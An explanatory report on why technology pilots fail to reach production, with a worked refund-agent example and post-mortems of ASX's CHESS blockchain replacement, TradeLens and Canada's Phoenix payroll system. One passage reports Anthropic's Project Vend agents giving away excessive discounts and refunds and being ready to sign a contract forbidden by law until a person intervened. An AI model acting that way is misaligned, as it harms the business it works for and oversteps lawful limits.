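# Why technology pilots fail to reach production, and what that predicts for AI agents

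## What separates a demonstration, a pilot and a system in production

A technology pilot is a time-limited trial of a new system with real users or real data, on a restricted scale. Organisations run pilots to find out whether a system that looked good in a presentation will work in their own offices, warehouses or call centres before they depend on it. Many pilots never reach production. Companies had this problem with shared blockchain ledgers in the late 2010s and now have it with artificial intelligence, where the most quoted figure is that 95% of company pilots fail. The meaning of such a figure depends on how "pilot" and "fail" are defined, and organisations use both words loosely.

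The usual path has four stages. A demonstration shows a system on cases its makers have chosen. A proof of concept is a small build that tests whether an idea works, without real users or consequences. A pilot follows, and then production, which is routine use in which people depend on the system and someone is responsible for keeping it running. The Australian Government's *AI transition stages and dimensions*, a guide for public agencies, compares the last three stages by users, data, cost and other factors. It lists tolerance for failure as high in a proof of concept and low in production.

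### One refund agent, four stages

In an invented example, an online shop that sells kitchen appliances receives about 2,000 refund requests a day, and its managers are considering having an AI agent handle them. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, choosing at least some of the steps itself. Here the tools are the shop's order database and payment system.

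In a demonstration, a supplier shows an agent handling a customer's complaint that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent finds the order, checks the date against the returns policy, refunds the customer and writes a polite reply, all in under a minute. The supplier chose and rehearsed this case and the eleven others in the presentation. If something goes wrong, the presenter starts again. Only one request is open at a time and no real money moves, so the worst possible result is that the supplier loses a sale. The demonstration proves that the agent can deal with a cracked kettle at least once, but not how often it would succeed.

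The managers like what they see and give two engineers a month for a proof of concept. The engineers connect the agent to a copy of the order database and run 300 old requests through it, plus some they made up. The shop now chooses the cases, so the supplier can't pick ones that flatter the agent, but they still have tidy records and known answers. When the agent misreads a date, an engineer rewrites its instructions and runs the case again. When a record is corrupt, the engineer deletes it. Nobody counts these repairs. Old requests also can't show how the agent would handle a customer who changes their story after a refusal. The engineers answer only to their manager, for a month's work, and the Australian Government regards failure at this stage as acceptable and expected.

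In the pilot, the agent handles real requests about small appliances, 50 a day for 40 working days. Customers now choose the cases. They attach the wrong receipt, ask for three things at once, and sometimes ask for things they aren't entitled to. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes many requests like these at a small shop that the company let an agent run for its own staff. After a second agent was added as its manager, discounts fell by about 80% and refunds tripled. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee stepped in. Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may well spot the problem, but a list of test cases written in advance is unlikely to have included an onion contract.

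In a careful pilot, staff see most errors before customers do. In the invented shop, two clerks approve every refund before the money goes out. That is sensible, but the pilot then measures the agent and the clerks together, so its results will look better than the agent's own. Presto Automation, which sold software for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, told investors that its product had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, this rate left out workers in the Philippines and India. Those workers entered every order with the first version of Presto's own technology, and about 70% of orders with a more advanced version that Presto began to pilot in June 2023. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

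Consumer law also applies to pilots. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces it in Britain, and its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), makes a business responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if a supplier built the agent. The guidance contains no exception for trials. One of its examples is a refund agent that sometimes overlooks the shop's own extended returns period. The CMA wants someone with suitable experience to review such exchanges regularly, which is easy enough in a pilot with two clerks.

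Production is harder because the agent receives all 2,000 daily requests, and several times that number in the first week of January. The clerks can read only a sample, plus whatever the agent passes on to them. Speed, capacity, recovery and security, known as non-functional requirements, now matter as much as good answers. For example, if the payment service fails for a minute, the agent must not pay the same customer twice when the service returns. A pilot with 50 requests a day may never have included an outage.

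Whether a rare fault shows up depends partly on how many requests the agent handles. Suppose one request in 5,000 is of a kind the agent gets badly wrong. The chance of meeting at least one of them among *n* requests is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^*n*. For the demo's 12 requests, that chance would be about 0.2% even if the supplier had drawn them at random. For the pilot's 2,000 requests it is about 33%, so the shop has about two chances in three of finishing the pilot without seeing the fault. In production, the fault turns up every two and a half days on average.

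Once a system is in production, the company that runs it can be held liable for its mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a traveller had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that the traveller could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, but another page on the site ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded the traveller about C$650 in damages. The sum is trivial for an airline, but a chatbot in production can give the same wrong answer to every customer who asks the same question.

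Official usage does not always follow this sequence. The *COV ITRM Glossary* from VITA, Virginia's state IT agency, defines a pilot both as a test of the full production system and as a live activity "rather than a test or experiment". Jowell (2003), in *Trying It Out*, a review of policy pilots for the UK Cabinet Office, rejects the second idea. He argues that a pilot is a test run, and that governments should not run one if they have already made up their minds. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, count an agent as "deployed" if it is in either pilot or production, and six of their 20 case studies were pilots. This definition suits their study of how engineers build working agents, but it cannot be used to find out how many pilots reach production.

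The best test of which stage a system has reached is probably whether it has an end date. A system that has run for two years without one, and that staff could no longer work without, is in production even if its owners still call it a pilot.

### Four outcomes that people call failure

If the shop never adopts the refund agent permanently, or adopts it with disappointing results, colleagues will say that the project failed, and they could mean four different things.

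The shop may have stopped the pilot because it had learned what it needed to. Perhaps the clerks noticed that most disputed refunds depend on the condition of the returned appliance, which someone in the warehouse has to inspect. In that case, eight weeks of modest spending would have saved the shop from building the wrong thing. Jowell recommended that governments treat a pilot that exposes a flawed policy as a success, because it may have averted a larger embarrassment.

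A pilot can also stall. The eight weeks end with decent results, but nobody decides what to do next. Finance has not budgeted for a proper connection to the payment system, the manager who wanted the agent has changed jobs, and the agent goes on answering 50 requests a day. A pilot is more likely to stall when the organisation wanted a demonstration all along. States of Change's *The challenge of innovation pilots* describes two such public-sector pilots, whose teams struggled to test anything new because others expected them to show off a recipe for success. One lesson in the Australian Government's *Scenario 2* is that expectations inflate easily unless the team explains unusual cases and poor data at the start.

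A rollback comes later, when something goes wrong with a live agent and the company withdraws it or returns to the previous system. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports a survey in which 74% of respondents had shut down or rolled back an AI agent for customer communications. The survey comes from Sinch, which sells customer-communication services and has an interest in the subject. The 74% is a share of respondents, not agents, so it would include a company that withdrew one agent and kept nine.

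Finally, a system can run for years without paying for itself. The refund agent works, but the clerks still check everything, so the shop pays for both the agent and the clerks. Enterprise blockchains, shared ledgers kept by a restricted group of organisations, are a real example. Rauchs, Blandin and colleagues (2019) found in the *2nd Global Enterprise Blockchain Benchmarking Study* that most networks in production were not yet used extensively.

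The four outcomes call for different remedies. A stalled pilot needs someone with a budget and the authority to decide, while a rollback points to a fault that the pilot missed or someone chose to ignore. People may also disagree about a single outcome. ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, summarises a framework for scoring a policy separately on how it was made, whether it met its goals and what its backers gained politically. A pilot can benefit its backers politically but do badly on the other two measures, which partly explains why sponsors announce successes that users never notice.

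### Conversion rates, and the fate of a technology

The conversion rate is the share of pilots that reach production within a stated time. If 100 shops start pilots in the same month, and 20 are in production after one year and 35 after two, the rate is 20% at one year and 35% at two. Without the period, the rate is nearly meaningless. Rauchs and colleagues put the median time from proof of concept to production at 25 months for the blockchain networks that completed the move, so a count after one year would have missed most of them. Statisticians call this right-censoring, which means that observation ends before the outcome is known.

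Even a well-measured conversion rate is a poor measure of quality. A pilot that taught the shop a useful lesson but never reached production counts as a failure, while an agent that the shop withdrew a month after launch counts as a success. A rate near 100% could mean that the pilots were excellently prepared, or that managers had already decided to launch and ran the pilots for show.

The rate also describes individual projects, and a technology can spread even when most projects that use it fail. Suppose each attempt at a refund agent has an independent 10% chance of reaching production. A shop that tries five times has a 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, chance of at least one success. Some shops will get an agent without ever running a pilot, because it will be added to the customer-service software they already pay for. A project can also reach production and work well while its technology falls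 out of use, leaving the owner with a system that fewer and fewer engineers know how to maintain.

### What an enterprise blockchain does

Companies that trade with one another keep separate records. An importer, a shipping line and a bank may each record the same delivery, and when their records differ, staff spend time on the phone finding out which is right. An enterprise blockchain replaces these records with one shared ledger. Member companies, or their contractors, run computers that hold copies of the ledger. When one member proposes a new entry, the others' computers check it against agreed rules and determine its place in the sequence. Cryptographic links between entries make later changes easy to detect.

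In the textbook version, an enterprise blockchain has a gatekeeper and a list of known members, who can sign contracts and penalise one another for cheating. Bitcoin works on a related principle but lets anyone join. Rauchs and colleagues examined 67 live networks and judged that 77% had little in common with the textbook version beyond the name and some shared components.

A shared ledger is useful because pairs of organisations no longer need to compare records, so with only one member it is just an awkward database. Ten firms that all trade with each other form 45 such pairs. The ledger covers one pair if two firms join and ten if five join, so half the firms bring less than a quarter of the benefit. The early members bear the cost while they wait for the rest. Rauchs and colleagues report that a single organisation had started 71% of the live networks and then had to persuade others to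 join, although they repeat the industry's phrase that the technology is a "team sport".

### What an AI agent does

A language model on its own produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a program that gives it instructions and a list of tools. In the shop, the model reads the customer's message and writes a request to look up the order. The program runs the search and returns the result to the model, which then writes another request, for the returns policy, a photograph of the damage or a payment of £34.99. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final reply or passes the case to a clerk.

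Conventional refund software follows steps that a programmer set in advance. An agent chooses at least some of its own steps, so it can handle a rambling message that doesn't fit a form. But this also means that testers can't list every possible sequence of steps beforehand, and that two similar messages may lead to different decisions. Engineers can limit the agent's choices, for instance by fixing the order of the steps or by letting it propose payments but not make them.

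The shop can also start using an agent right away, without needing its competitors, its bank or anyone else to join. In that respect an agent is much easier to adopt than a shared ledger, and any forecast based on blockchain's record has to allow for the difference.

### Which evidence answers which question

Evidence on why pilots fail comes in six main forms. They often seem to contradict one another when in fact they answer different questions.

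| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Post-mortems of single projects | What went wrong, and in what order? | How common the same failure is elsewhere |
| Counts of many projects | How often do projects of this type reach production? | Why the others did not |
| Trials with a comparison group | Did the system cause the improvement? | Whether the effect lasts in wider use |
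| Surveys of companies | What do managers and engineers report? | Whether the reports are accurate |
| Laboratory tests | How often does an agent complete a set task, and does it do so every time? | How it copes with customers and faults outside the test |
| Observation of live systems | What do agents do in daily use, and under whose supervision? | What became of the systems that never went live |

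## Post-mortems of three large projects

A post-mortem is an account of a failed project, written afterwards from its plans, emails, test results and interviews. Three large failures have left unusually full records. The Australian stock exchange spent years building a blockchain system that never went live. Maersk and IBM launched a blockchain shipping platform and closed it about four years later. The Canadian government switched on a payroll system, which did not use a blockchain, that paid tens of thousands of people late or incorrectly. Comparing the three helps to separate the faults of blockchain from those of large projects in general.

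### The Australian stock exchange's new ledger

After investors trade shares on the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX), a system called CHESS moves the shares to the buyer and the money to the seller. It also keeps the record of who owns what. The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), the country's central bank, helps supervise it. According to the RBA's *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities*, the share market could not function without CHESS, but by 2022 the software was more than 25 years old and getting harder to maintain.

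In 2016 ASX picked the software company Digital Asset to design a replacement. The new system would use a distributed ledger, the type of technology that includes blockchain. VMware, a larger technology company, later took over the ledger, and Digital Asset used its own programming language, Daml, to write the application that ran on it. The launch date slipped from April 2021 to April 2023, and then to late 2024 at the earliest. In September 2022 the consultancy Accenture began a 12-week review for ASX.

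Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) attributes much of the trouble to conflicts between trades that change the same record. Suppose a pension fund holds 10,000 shares in a mining company, and the system starts processing two trades at the same moment, one selling 1,000 shares and the other buying 500. Both trades read the current holding of 10,000. The first would change the record to 9,000 and the second to 10,500. If the ledger accepted both, the later change would overwrite the earlier one. So the ledger accepts the first to arrive and rejects the second, which refers to a record that is now out of date. The second trade has to start again, read 9,000 and write 9,500.

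The safeguard has given the right answer, but the clash, which engineers call contention, takes time. Each attempt has to travel from the application to a computer called a client node, on to the ledger, and back again. If this round trip takes half a second, one holding can change at most twice a second, however many computers ASX buys, and 1,000 trades in it would take more than eight minutes even if none of them clashed. A conventional central database also has to put the changes in order, but it can usually work much faster because they don't have to travel as far.

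Engineers could batch the 1,000 trades, adding them up and changing the holding once, but Daml and VMware's ledger both limited how much data could go through in one piece. Large batches would have to be split, and the pieces could clash with one another again. If some pieces succeeded and others failed, staff might have to repair the ledger by hand. Accenture named four underlying drivers of the project's problems: latency (delay), contention between simultaneous transactions, batching, and technical size limits. Latency makes contention worse, engineers use batches to get around contention, and the size limits restrict the batches.

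ASX and Digital Asset had already listed six "core issues". Accenture rated three of them as highly critical: the records of holdings, the batch process that settles trades, and bulk processes more generally. The other three concerned matching transactions between two parties, notifying the companies that issue shares, and the special treatment of some trades around events such as dividends. In load tests, settlement runs of more than 100,000 transactions failed because of the data or because they ran out of time. Yet the RBA understood that the software could process the volumes of the time in normal circumstances, so a pilot in an ordinary week might have gone well.

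Accenture's progress figures show that a project can look nearly two-thirds finished and still be far from launch. Digital Asset had delivered 63% of the planned scope for testing, but most of that was functional, covering actions the system performs, such as registering a trade. 77% of the non-functional capabilities, such as speed and recovery, were still undelivered. Accenture also expected planned repairs to affect about 45% of the functional components already in testing. If nearly everything delivered was functional, only about 35% of the total scope (0.63 × 0.55) was both delivered and likely to stay unchanged.

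The way the companies tested helped to hide this. Digital Asset ran its own tests without a ledger, so they could not show how the ledger would behave under heavy load. ASX had only one environment for testing the performance of the ledger, the application and the other components together, so problems emerged late. The application also quit when it met certain business errors. Testers then wiped the data and loaded a fresh copy, which is harmless in a test but impossible with a country's real shareholdings.

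ASX gained surprisingly little in exchange for the delay, which came from the consensus layer, where the members' computers agree on each entry. That delay is worthwhile when organisations don't trust any one of them to keep the record alone. Australian brokers already relied on ASX to keep the record, and only ASX could have written to the new ledger. Accenture concluded that ASX's position as the final source of truth removed many of the technology's benefits, and that brokers gained little from having business rules run on the ledger. The slower design did leave ASX the option of giving its customers their own nodes later, but ASX had not used it.

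ASX's managers knew that the project was in trouble well before Accenture arrived. Justice Markovic (2026) set out the sequence in the Federal Court judgment *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v ASX Limited (No 2)*. In July 2021 ASX promised software suppliers that the first industry test environment would open with all its functional and non-functional components. When it opened in November, the project's steering group privately regarded it as "effectively a 'beta' version". On 7 December Digital Asset proposed a plan that would not deliver a complete and fast enough application until November 2022, and ASX rejected it. Two weeks later the steering group rated the project red, the worst of three ratings. On 10 February 2022, a day after its boards had discussed that rating, ASX told the market that the project was "progressing well". About six weeks later it warned of a likely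 delay.

In November 2022, ASX paused the project and wrote off A$245–255 million before tax, or A$172–179 million after tax, according to Markets Media's *ASX Reassesses CHESS Blockchain Replacement* (2022). These figures exclude what brokers and software suppliers had spent preparing their own systems. ASX later set up a programme of up to A$70 million, partly to acknowledge the delay.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates the country's financial markets, and the RBA called the pause "a significant setback". The same day, they wrote to ASX's boards in *Expectations for current CHESS and CHESS replacement* (2022) that the exchange had to significantly improve its design and delivery capabilities. ASIC sued ASX in 2024, and in July 2026 the court ordered the exchange to pay a A$20.5 million penalty for the "progressing well" statement, plus A$3 million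 in costs. ASIC accepted that ASX had not set out to mislead anyone.

ASX's second attempt to replace CHESS uses conventional technology. According to ASIC's *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026), ASX split the work into two releases, and the first, which covers clearing (working out who owes what to whom), went live on 20 April 2026. ASX's *CHESS Release 1 Go-Live* (2026) reports more than 3.5 million trades on the first day without any problem for brokers. FX News Group's *ASX confirms Release 1 of CHESS Project ready to provide clearing services* (2026) puts the cost of this release at around A$125 million. The second release, for settlement and the ownership records, will cost another A$270–320 million and has a target date of 2029, according to Business News Australia's *ASX agrees to pay $20.5m penalty over misleading statements*. It includes batch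 settlement and holdings, where the blockchain design had its worst problems, so the conventional design has not yet been shown to handle them.

Meanwhile, the old system has to keep running. The Straits Times' *Australia's ASX says 'turning point' reached after trading outages* (2026) describes three years of trading outages and settlement delays, after which ASIC ordered ASX to hold an extra A$150 million in capital. The Business Times' *RBA says ASX clearing facilities still fall short in key areas* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the central bank still found that the governance and risk management of ASX's clearing and settlement facilities fell short.

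### TradeLens, a platform that worked and closed

A container shipment generates paperwork for the exporter, the shipping line, freight forwarders, ports and customs. TradeLens put these documents and the container's movements on a single blockchain-based platform. IBM developed it with a division of Maersk, then the world's largest container line, and the companies announced it in 2018. Unlike the Australian share market, ocean shipping has no central operator whose records everyone accepts, so a shared ledger had a clearer purpose.

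The platform grew quickly. ABI Research, a firm of technology analysts, counted five of the six largest ocean carriers on it by mid-2019, covering more than half of the world's container volume. That share reflects the size of the carriers more than the number of containers TradeLens was tracking. Although two of the large carriers, Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express, completed their integration only in June 2021 (IBM, 2021), TradeLens had gone far beyond a pilot.

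Maersk (2022) nevertheless announced that TradeLens would go offline by the end of March 2023. Rotem Hershko, the company's head of business platforms, said that the partners had "successfully developed a viable platform" but had not achieved "full global industry collaboration", and that TradeLens had therefore not become commercially viable as an independent business.

A shared record of a shipment is complete only if everyone who handles the shipment contributes to it, so it isn't enough that carriers with half the world's traffic have signed up. Suppose a shipment involves six organisations, each with an independent 80% chance of being on the platform. The chance that all six are on it is 0.8^6, or about 26%. For the other shipments, somebody still has to chase documents by email, and the customer pays for the new system without being able to drop the old one. Real membership is not independent,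 since a large port and its regular carriers may well join together, but a platform can still sign up most of an industry without covering most of its shipments.

Rival carriers had an obvious reason to hesitate. Joining TradeLens meant making a business partly owned by their largest competitor more valuable, and sending it details of their own customers' shipments, however carefully it guarded them. Carriers that helped make the platform indispensable might also have had little say over its later terms. IBM called TradeLens "open and neutral" in 2021, and Maersk used the same words when it closed the platform, but a promise of neutrality protects a carrier less than a share of control would. This is an inference from who ran the platform, since Maersk didn't explain in its announcement why anyone held back.

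The official reason is convenient for Maersk, which can attribute the failure to the industry. The known facts fit another explanation about as well, which is that customers may not have valued the service enough to cover its running costs. The platform could not support itself even with most of the largest carriers on board, so it may have needed a better price or a better product more than it needed the remaining carriers. Choosing between the two explanations would require the platform's revenue, costs and fees, none of which Maersk gave when it announced the closure. ABI Research's note repeats Maersk's reason, so it is not independent support.

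### Phoenix, a payroll system that skipped its pilot

Phoenix used much more ordinary technology. In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees about C$22 billion a year. It chose PeopleSoft, a commercial payroll product, and hired IBM to adapt it. At the same time, the government moved the pay advisers of 46 departments and agencies, who process pay and correct mistakes, to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It expected to save about C$70 million a year, largely because fewer advisers would do the work.

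The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) covers the project from its beginnings to its launch. The project's problems started with its budget. In spring 2012, IBM told Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department responsible, that the system would cost C$274 million to build and implement, but the government had approved C$155 million three years earlier. The department did not consider asking for more money. Instead, the three executives in charge worked with IBM to reduce the work to fit the budget, cutting the estimate by more than two-fifths.

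The Phoenix executives removed or deferred more than 100 important functions, including retroactive pay, which the government owes, for example, to an employee who stood in for a manager and gets the higher rate afterwards. They planned to add the missing functions once all 101 departments and agencies had moved to Phoenix. They also cut the gap between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two. With a longer gap, the first wave could have served as a pilot for the second, but two months left little time to learn from it.

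Testing suffered too, and nobody tested the system as a whole. The department had listed 984 functions that Phoenix needed at launch, and the auditors checked 111 of them. Thirty were missing. About a fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and the department never retested those. Roughly 46 of the 111, or two in five, were therefore either missing or known to have failed.

A real pilot could have caught some of this. The department had planned to try Phoenix in one department while the old system continued to pay employees, so mistakes in Phoenix would not have affected anyone's pay. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects in critical functions, and because rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch. They still continued towards a launch in which far more people would depend on the system. The department did not assess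 the consequences of cancelling the pilot.

The new pay centre was overloaded even before Phoenix arrived. Advisers had previously handled an average of 184 employees' files each. The plan assumed 200 after the move to Miramichi and 400 with Phoenix. By July 2015 the department knew that the average had fallen to about 150, because many experienced advisers had not moved and their replacements were still learning. The centre's 460 advisers could manage about 69,000 files, but they already had 92,000, and another 92,000 were on the way. At 150 files each, the full load of 184,000 would have needed more than 1,200 advisers, which is about the number of positions the government had planned to eliminate.

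In January 2016, 14 departments and agencies reported significant concerns about training, testing and the pay centre. In February, Gartner, a consultancy, warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments with simple pay arrangements, and running the old and new systems in parallel. The executives did not consider this advice before the launch. They had their own outside review, in which S.i. Systems concluded that Phoenix was ready. But the executives had approved the reviewers' questions and the list of people to interview, all of whom worked on the project. The conclusion also contradicted the reviewers' own findings about security and contingency plans.

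On 18 February the executives told the Deputy Minister, the department's most senior official, that everything was ready. Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies six days later and in the other 67 in April. There was no proper way to return to the old system. In all but one of the scenarios in the contingency plan, Phoenix would keep running while staff sorted out the problem. The executives had also warned other departments that a delay would be risky, because the government lacked the money and the pay advisers to keep the old system going. Before anyone knew whether Phoenix worked, the savings plan had already made it harder to fall back on the old system.

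About 30% of employees had errors in their pay on 6 April 2016, and about 51% had them a year later. By June 2017 there were more than 494,500 outstanding pay requests, and errors had left over C$520 million in pay outstanding. The C$520 million adds overpayments to underpayments, so it is a measure of the total errors and not of the government's losses. The cost to the government had reached hundreds of millions of dollars by 2018, according to the auditors, who called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

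### Where the causes overlap

The two state-scale systems, CHESS and Phoenix, went wrong in a similar order. Both teams built and checked individual functions first, and put off finding out whether the whole system could handle real volumes and awkward cases. By the time they found out, they had published dates or fixed budgets to defend. To stay on schedule, each project made its next milestone easier to reach. ASX opened its test environment without everything it had promised, and the Canadian executives dropped Phoenix's pilot.

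Both projects failed even though people in charge knew about the problems. ASX's boards knew about the red status, but the news did not reach the public. In Canada, the Phoenix executives had test results that listed major defects, but the bad news did not reach the Deputy Minister, because everything that official heard about the project came from the executives running it.

TradeLens fits this pattern poorly. Its owners seem to have had a working system but could not persuade the industry to use it. More testing would not have helped much, because a technical test cannot show whether a competitor will still want to be a member in three years. Rauchs and colleagues found that single organisations had started most live blockchain networks, which suggests that other founders faced the same problem.

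The damage depended heavily on whether the old system was still running. ASX lost about A$250 million, but CHESS kept settling trades, with 100% availability during the period the RBA assessed in 2022. In Canada, part of the damage fell on public servants because Phoenix had already taken over their pay. ASX might have ended up in a similar position if it had gone ahead, because it planned to switch systems all at once, having judged it impractical to run both in parallel.

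ASX was also under much closer outside supervision. In 2021, regulators had imposed licence conditions requiring an independent expert and formal statements from senior executives that the system was ready. These checks did not save the project. In February 2022, the month of the "progressing well" statement, the accounting firm EY judged that ASX's programme of some 40 reviews was fit for purpose, but EY was assessing the plan for checking the software, not the software itself. The checks may have made it harder to launch a system that was not ready, which is the main argument for requiring independent sign-off before an AI agent goes live. We can't tell from the record, since ASX might well have delayed the launch anyway.

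### Was the technology sound?

After failures like these, supporters of a technology often say that it was sound and people used it badly. *The closure of TradeLens*, an article in the Port of Barcelona's PierNext, makes roughly this case. It treats the platform as proof that blockchain can solve several problems in tracing cargo, and the closure as a sign that technology alone is not enough.

Accenture's review of the CHESS replacement gives this reply some support. The reviewers found the Daml code to be of high quality, with consistent patterns and about half as many lines as the old system needed for similar functions. They did not blame the code for the core issues, but faulted the design. ASX and Digital Asset had based the requirements on how the old CHESS worked, with little adjustment for a distributed system, and had then put most of the business rules on the ledger without first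 working out which ones belonged there.

However, Accenture looked at only a sample of the code, found that automated tests did not cover all of it, and expected that programmers who could maintain it would be hard to find. More importantly, some of the problems were inherent in the technology. Distributed systems are slower because their parts have to communicate, and the reviewers noted that Daml has drawbacks compared with traditional tools when a program must add up totals or update many records at once. Settling a day's share trades requires a lot of both. A better design could have moved some of this work off the ledger, but that would have weakened the case for having a ledger.

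"Sound technology, bad use" is a fair description of CHESS only if the bad use includes the decision to use a distributed ledger at all. Otherwise, any failure can be excused as misuse. To be useful, the explanation has to specify the bad uses in advance. ASX could have identified this one, since it knew before it started that it was the market's central operator and that brokers accepted its records.

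CHESS and TradeLens point to a problem for enterprise blockchain. One powerful organisation can order and pay for a shared ledger, but it may have little need to share control of the record. A shared ledger is more useful among rivals with no accepted record-keeper, but then the organisation that starts it has to persuade the others that it won't take advantage of them. Two cases cannot show how often this happens, though the problem follows from the purpose of a shared ledger. Phoenix is more relevant to AI agents, because they mostly don't face this problem. It shows that a system can fail even when its owners have no rivals to persuade, if they launch it without finding out whether it works.

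### What post-mortems cannot show

Anyone who investigates a failure already knows how it ended, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The better post-mortems reduce this problem by using documents from the time. Canada's auditors analysed the emails of ten senior executives, and the Australian judgment relies on board papers and status reports written by ASX's staff. These records prove that people had warnings, but not that such warnings were unusual. Staff on a large project nearly always worry about something, and managers can't stop work for every worry if they are to launch anything.

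Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 large projects fail, and that 18 of the failures and 40 of the 80 successes had a red status at some point. A red status would then appear in 90% of the failures, but only 31% of the projects with a red status (18 of 58) would have failed. Someone who read only the post-mortems would see the 90% and conclude that a red status is an excellent predictor of failure. It does raise the chance of failure from 20% to 31%, so it is worth attention, but most projects that had one still succeeded. Post-mortems can't supply the real numbers, because nobody commissions them for projects that go live on time, so the data has to come from counts of projects that include the successes.

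The people who write or pay for post-mortems often also have something at stake. ASX hired Accenture and set the scope of its review. Accenture started from a list of issues that ASX and Digital Asset had drawn up, and it did not evaluate VMware's ledger, the transfer of data from the old system, or ASX's organisation as a whole. The review is therefore much better evidence about the application's design than about who was to blame. Accenture called its ratings of the project's management "subjective". A more complete review might have found more faults in the ledger or in ASX's leadership.

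The court judgment has a similar weakness. Its facts come from a settlement between ASX and ASIC, which Business News Australia reported had reduced the case from three alleged contraventions to one. Digital Asset was not a party, although ASX's complaints about its delays take up much of the account. The Canadian audit is the most independent of these accounts, but its purpose was to judge whether one department had managed the project well. It did not examine the events that led to the centralisation of pay advisers, and it covered what happened after the launch only by reference to an earlier audit. An inquiry with a different brief might have given more weight to the complexity of the government's pay rules, or to the savings the government had promised in advance.

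A fair comparison would pair each failure with a similar project that succeeded. The closest match here is the first release of the new CHESS, which has the same owner, market and regulators as the blockchain version. It went live without a distributed ledger, but ASX also changed its supplier, bought an existing product, divided the work into two parts and began with clearing. ASX had also learned from an expensive mistake, and the regulators were watching closely. Any of these differences could explain the better result, so the comparison doesn't show that the ledger caused the earlier failure. It will also remain incomplete until the second release has settled trades on a high-volume day.

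## Counts of how many blockchain and IT projects reached use

To find out how often projects fail, researchers have to list the projects of one type, including the successes, and count how many reached production. Several teams have done this for enterprise blockchain, and their estimates of the share that reached production range from under 5% to 23% for 2018 to 2020. Much of the gap arises because the teams drew their lists from different sources, many of the projects were too young to judge, and "production" could mean a system in daily use or a product with no customers.

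### The blockchain networks that went live

Between April and June 2019, Rauchs and colleagues at the University of Cambridge searched press releases, news articles and project directories for blockchain networks in production. They collected data on 67 networks from 25 countries and estimated that hundreds existed. The median time from proof of concept to production was 25 months, with about 18 months before the pilot began and seven after. Some small networks with a simple purpose went live within six months, while some large ones took more than four and a half years.

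These times probably understate how long new projects will take, because the sample includes only networks that had gone live by the time data collection ended. A network that began its proof of concept in January 2018 had to go live within about 17 months to be included, so the longer times of slower networks that started then were left out.

A single founder, often a company with a dominant market position, started 71% of the networks, and consortia started another 22%. Most networks (88%) served several independent organisations. Of these shared networks, 57% linked business partners such as manufacturers and their suppliers, and direct competitors jointly ran only 19%.

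Few of the networks were blockchains in the full sense. Rauchs and colleagues reserve the term "multi-party consensus system" for a network in which several organisations agree on shared records without a central coordinator. Only two networks (3% of the sample) fully met this definition, another 20% planned to, and 77% had little in common with it. In 81% of the networks, a single organisation led the governance. A company can put a centrally run system with some blockchain components into production much more easily than a ledger that rivals control jointly, so production rates for "blockchain" mostly show how often companies complete the easier task.

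The Cambridge sample contains only projects that went live, so it can't be used to calculate a conversion rate. Public-sector projects may have gone live less often than others, since the public sector accounted for 13% of the uses people were exploring in the team's 2017 study but only 3% of live networks in 2019. Rauchs and colleagues suggest that some public projects had stopped or were still in development. The comparison is rough because the two studies sorted industries differently.

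### 271 supply-chain projects

In *An Analysis of Blockchain Adoption in Supply Chains Between 2010 and 2020*, Vadgama and Tasca (2020) also included unfinished and failed projects. In May and June 2020, they gathered public information on 271 projects that used blockchain in supply chains, for example to trace food or manage freight. They classed 23.2% (63 projects) as in production, 45.4% (123) as in pilot, 21.8% (59) as in development and 9.6% (26) as failed.

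Vadgama and Tasca define both "pilot" and "production" generously. A pilot can be a proof of concept. Production means that industry is deploying the system and that partners and clients can buy and use it, though they acknowledge that a startup with a finished product but no users could qualify. They counted a project as failed if they found confirmation that its owners had abandoned it, or if no update had appeared for more than a year. A company could therefore keep a dead project in the pilot category by publishing an update at least once a year. They suspect that some organisations do make inactive projects look active, either to avoid admitting failure or to be ready if the market improves.

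Startups had the highest production rate, at 28.7%, compared with 17% for companies listed on a stock exchange and 10% each for consortia and governments. A startup can put its software on sale by itself, which may be enough to count as production, while a consortium has to get its members to agree on a system and connect to it. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that startups are better at finishing projects. The consortium rate is also based on only four successes among 40 projects, and two more would have raised it to 15%.

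The list probably overstates the share of blockchain projects that reached use. Vadgama and Tasca could find only projects that someone had publicised in English, and a company that quietly drops a pilot has no reason to publicise it. They also think they missed many Chinese projects, though it's hard to say whether including those would raise or lower the share.

### Projects too young to judge

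More than half of the 271 projects (56.8%) began in 2017 or 2018. When Vadgama and Tasca counted them in mid-2020, these projects were about 18 months to three and a half years old. At the median Cambridge pace of 25 months, a project that began after May 2018 would not yet have reached production, so the count is heavily right-censored.

The final success rate could range from 23%, if none of the 182 projects in pilot or development reaches production, to 90%, if all of them do. Excluding these projects leaves 63 successes and 26 failures, a success rate of 71%, but that is probably too high because failures are harder to detect than launches.

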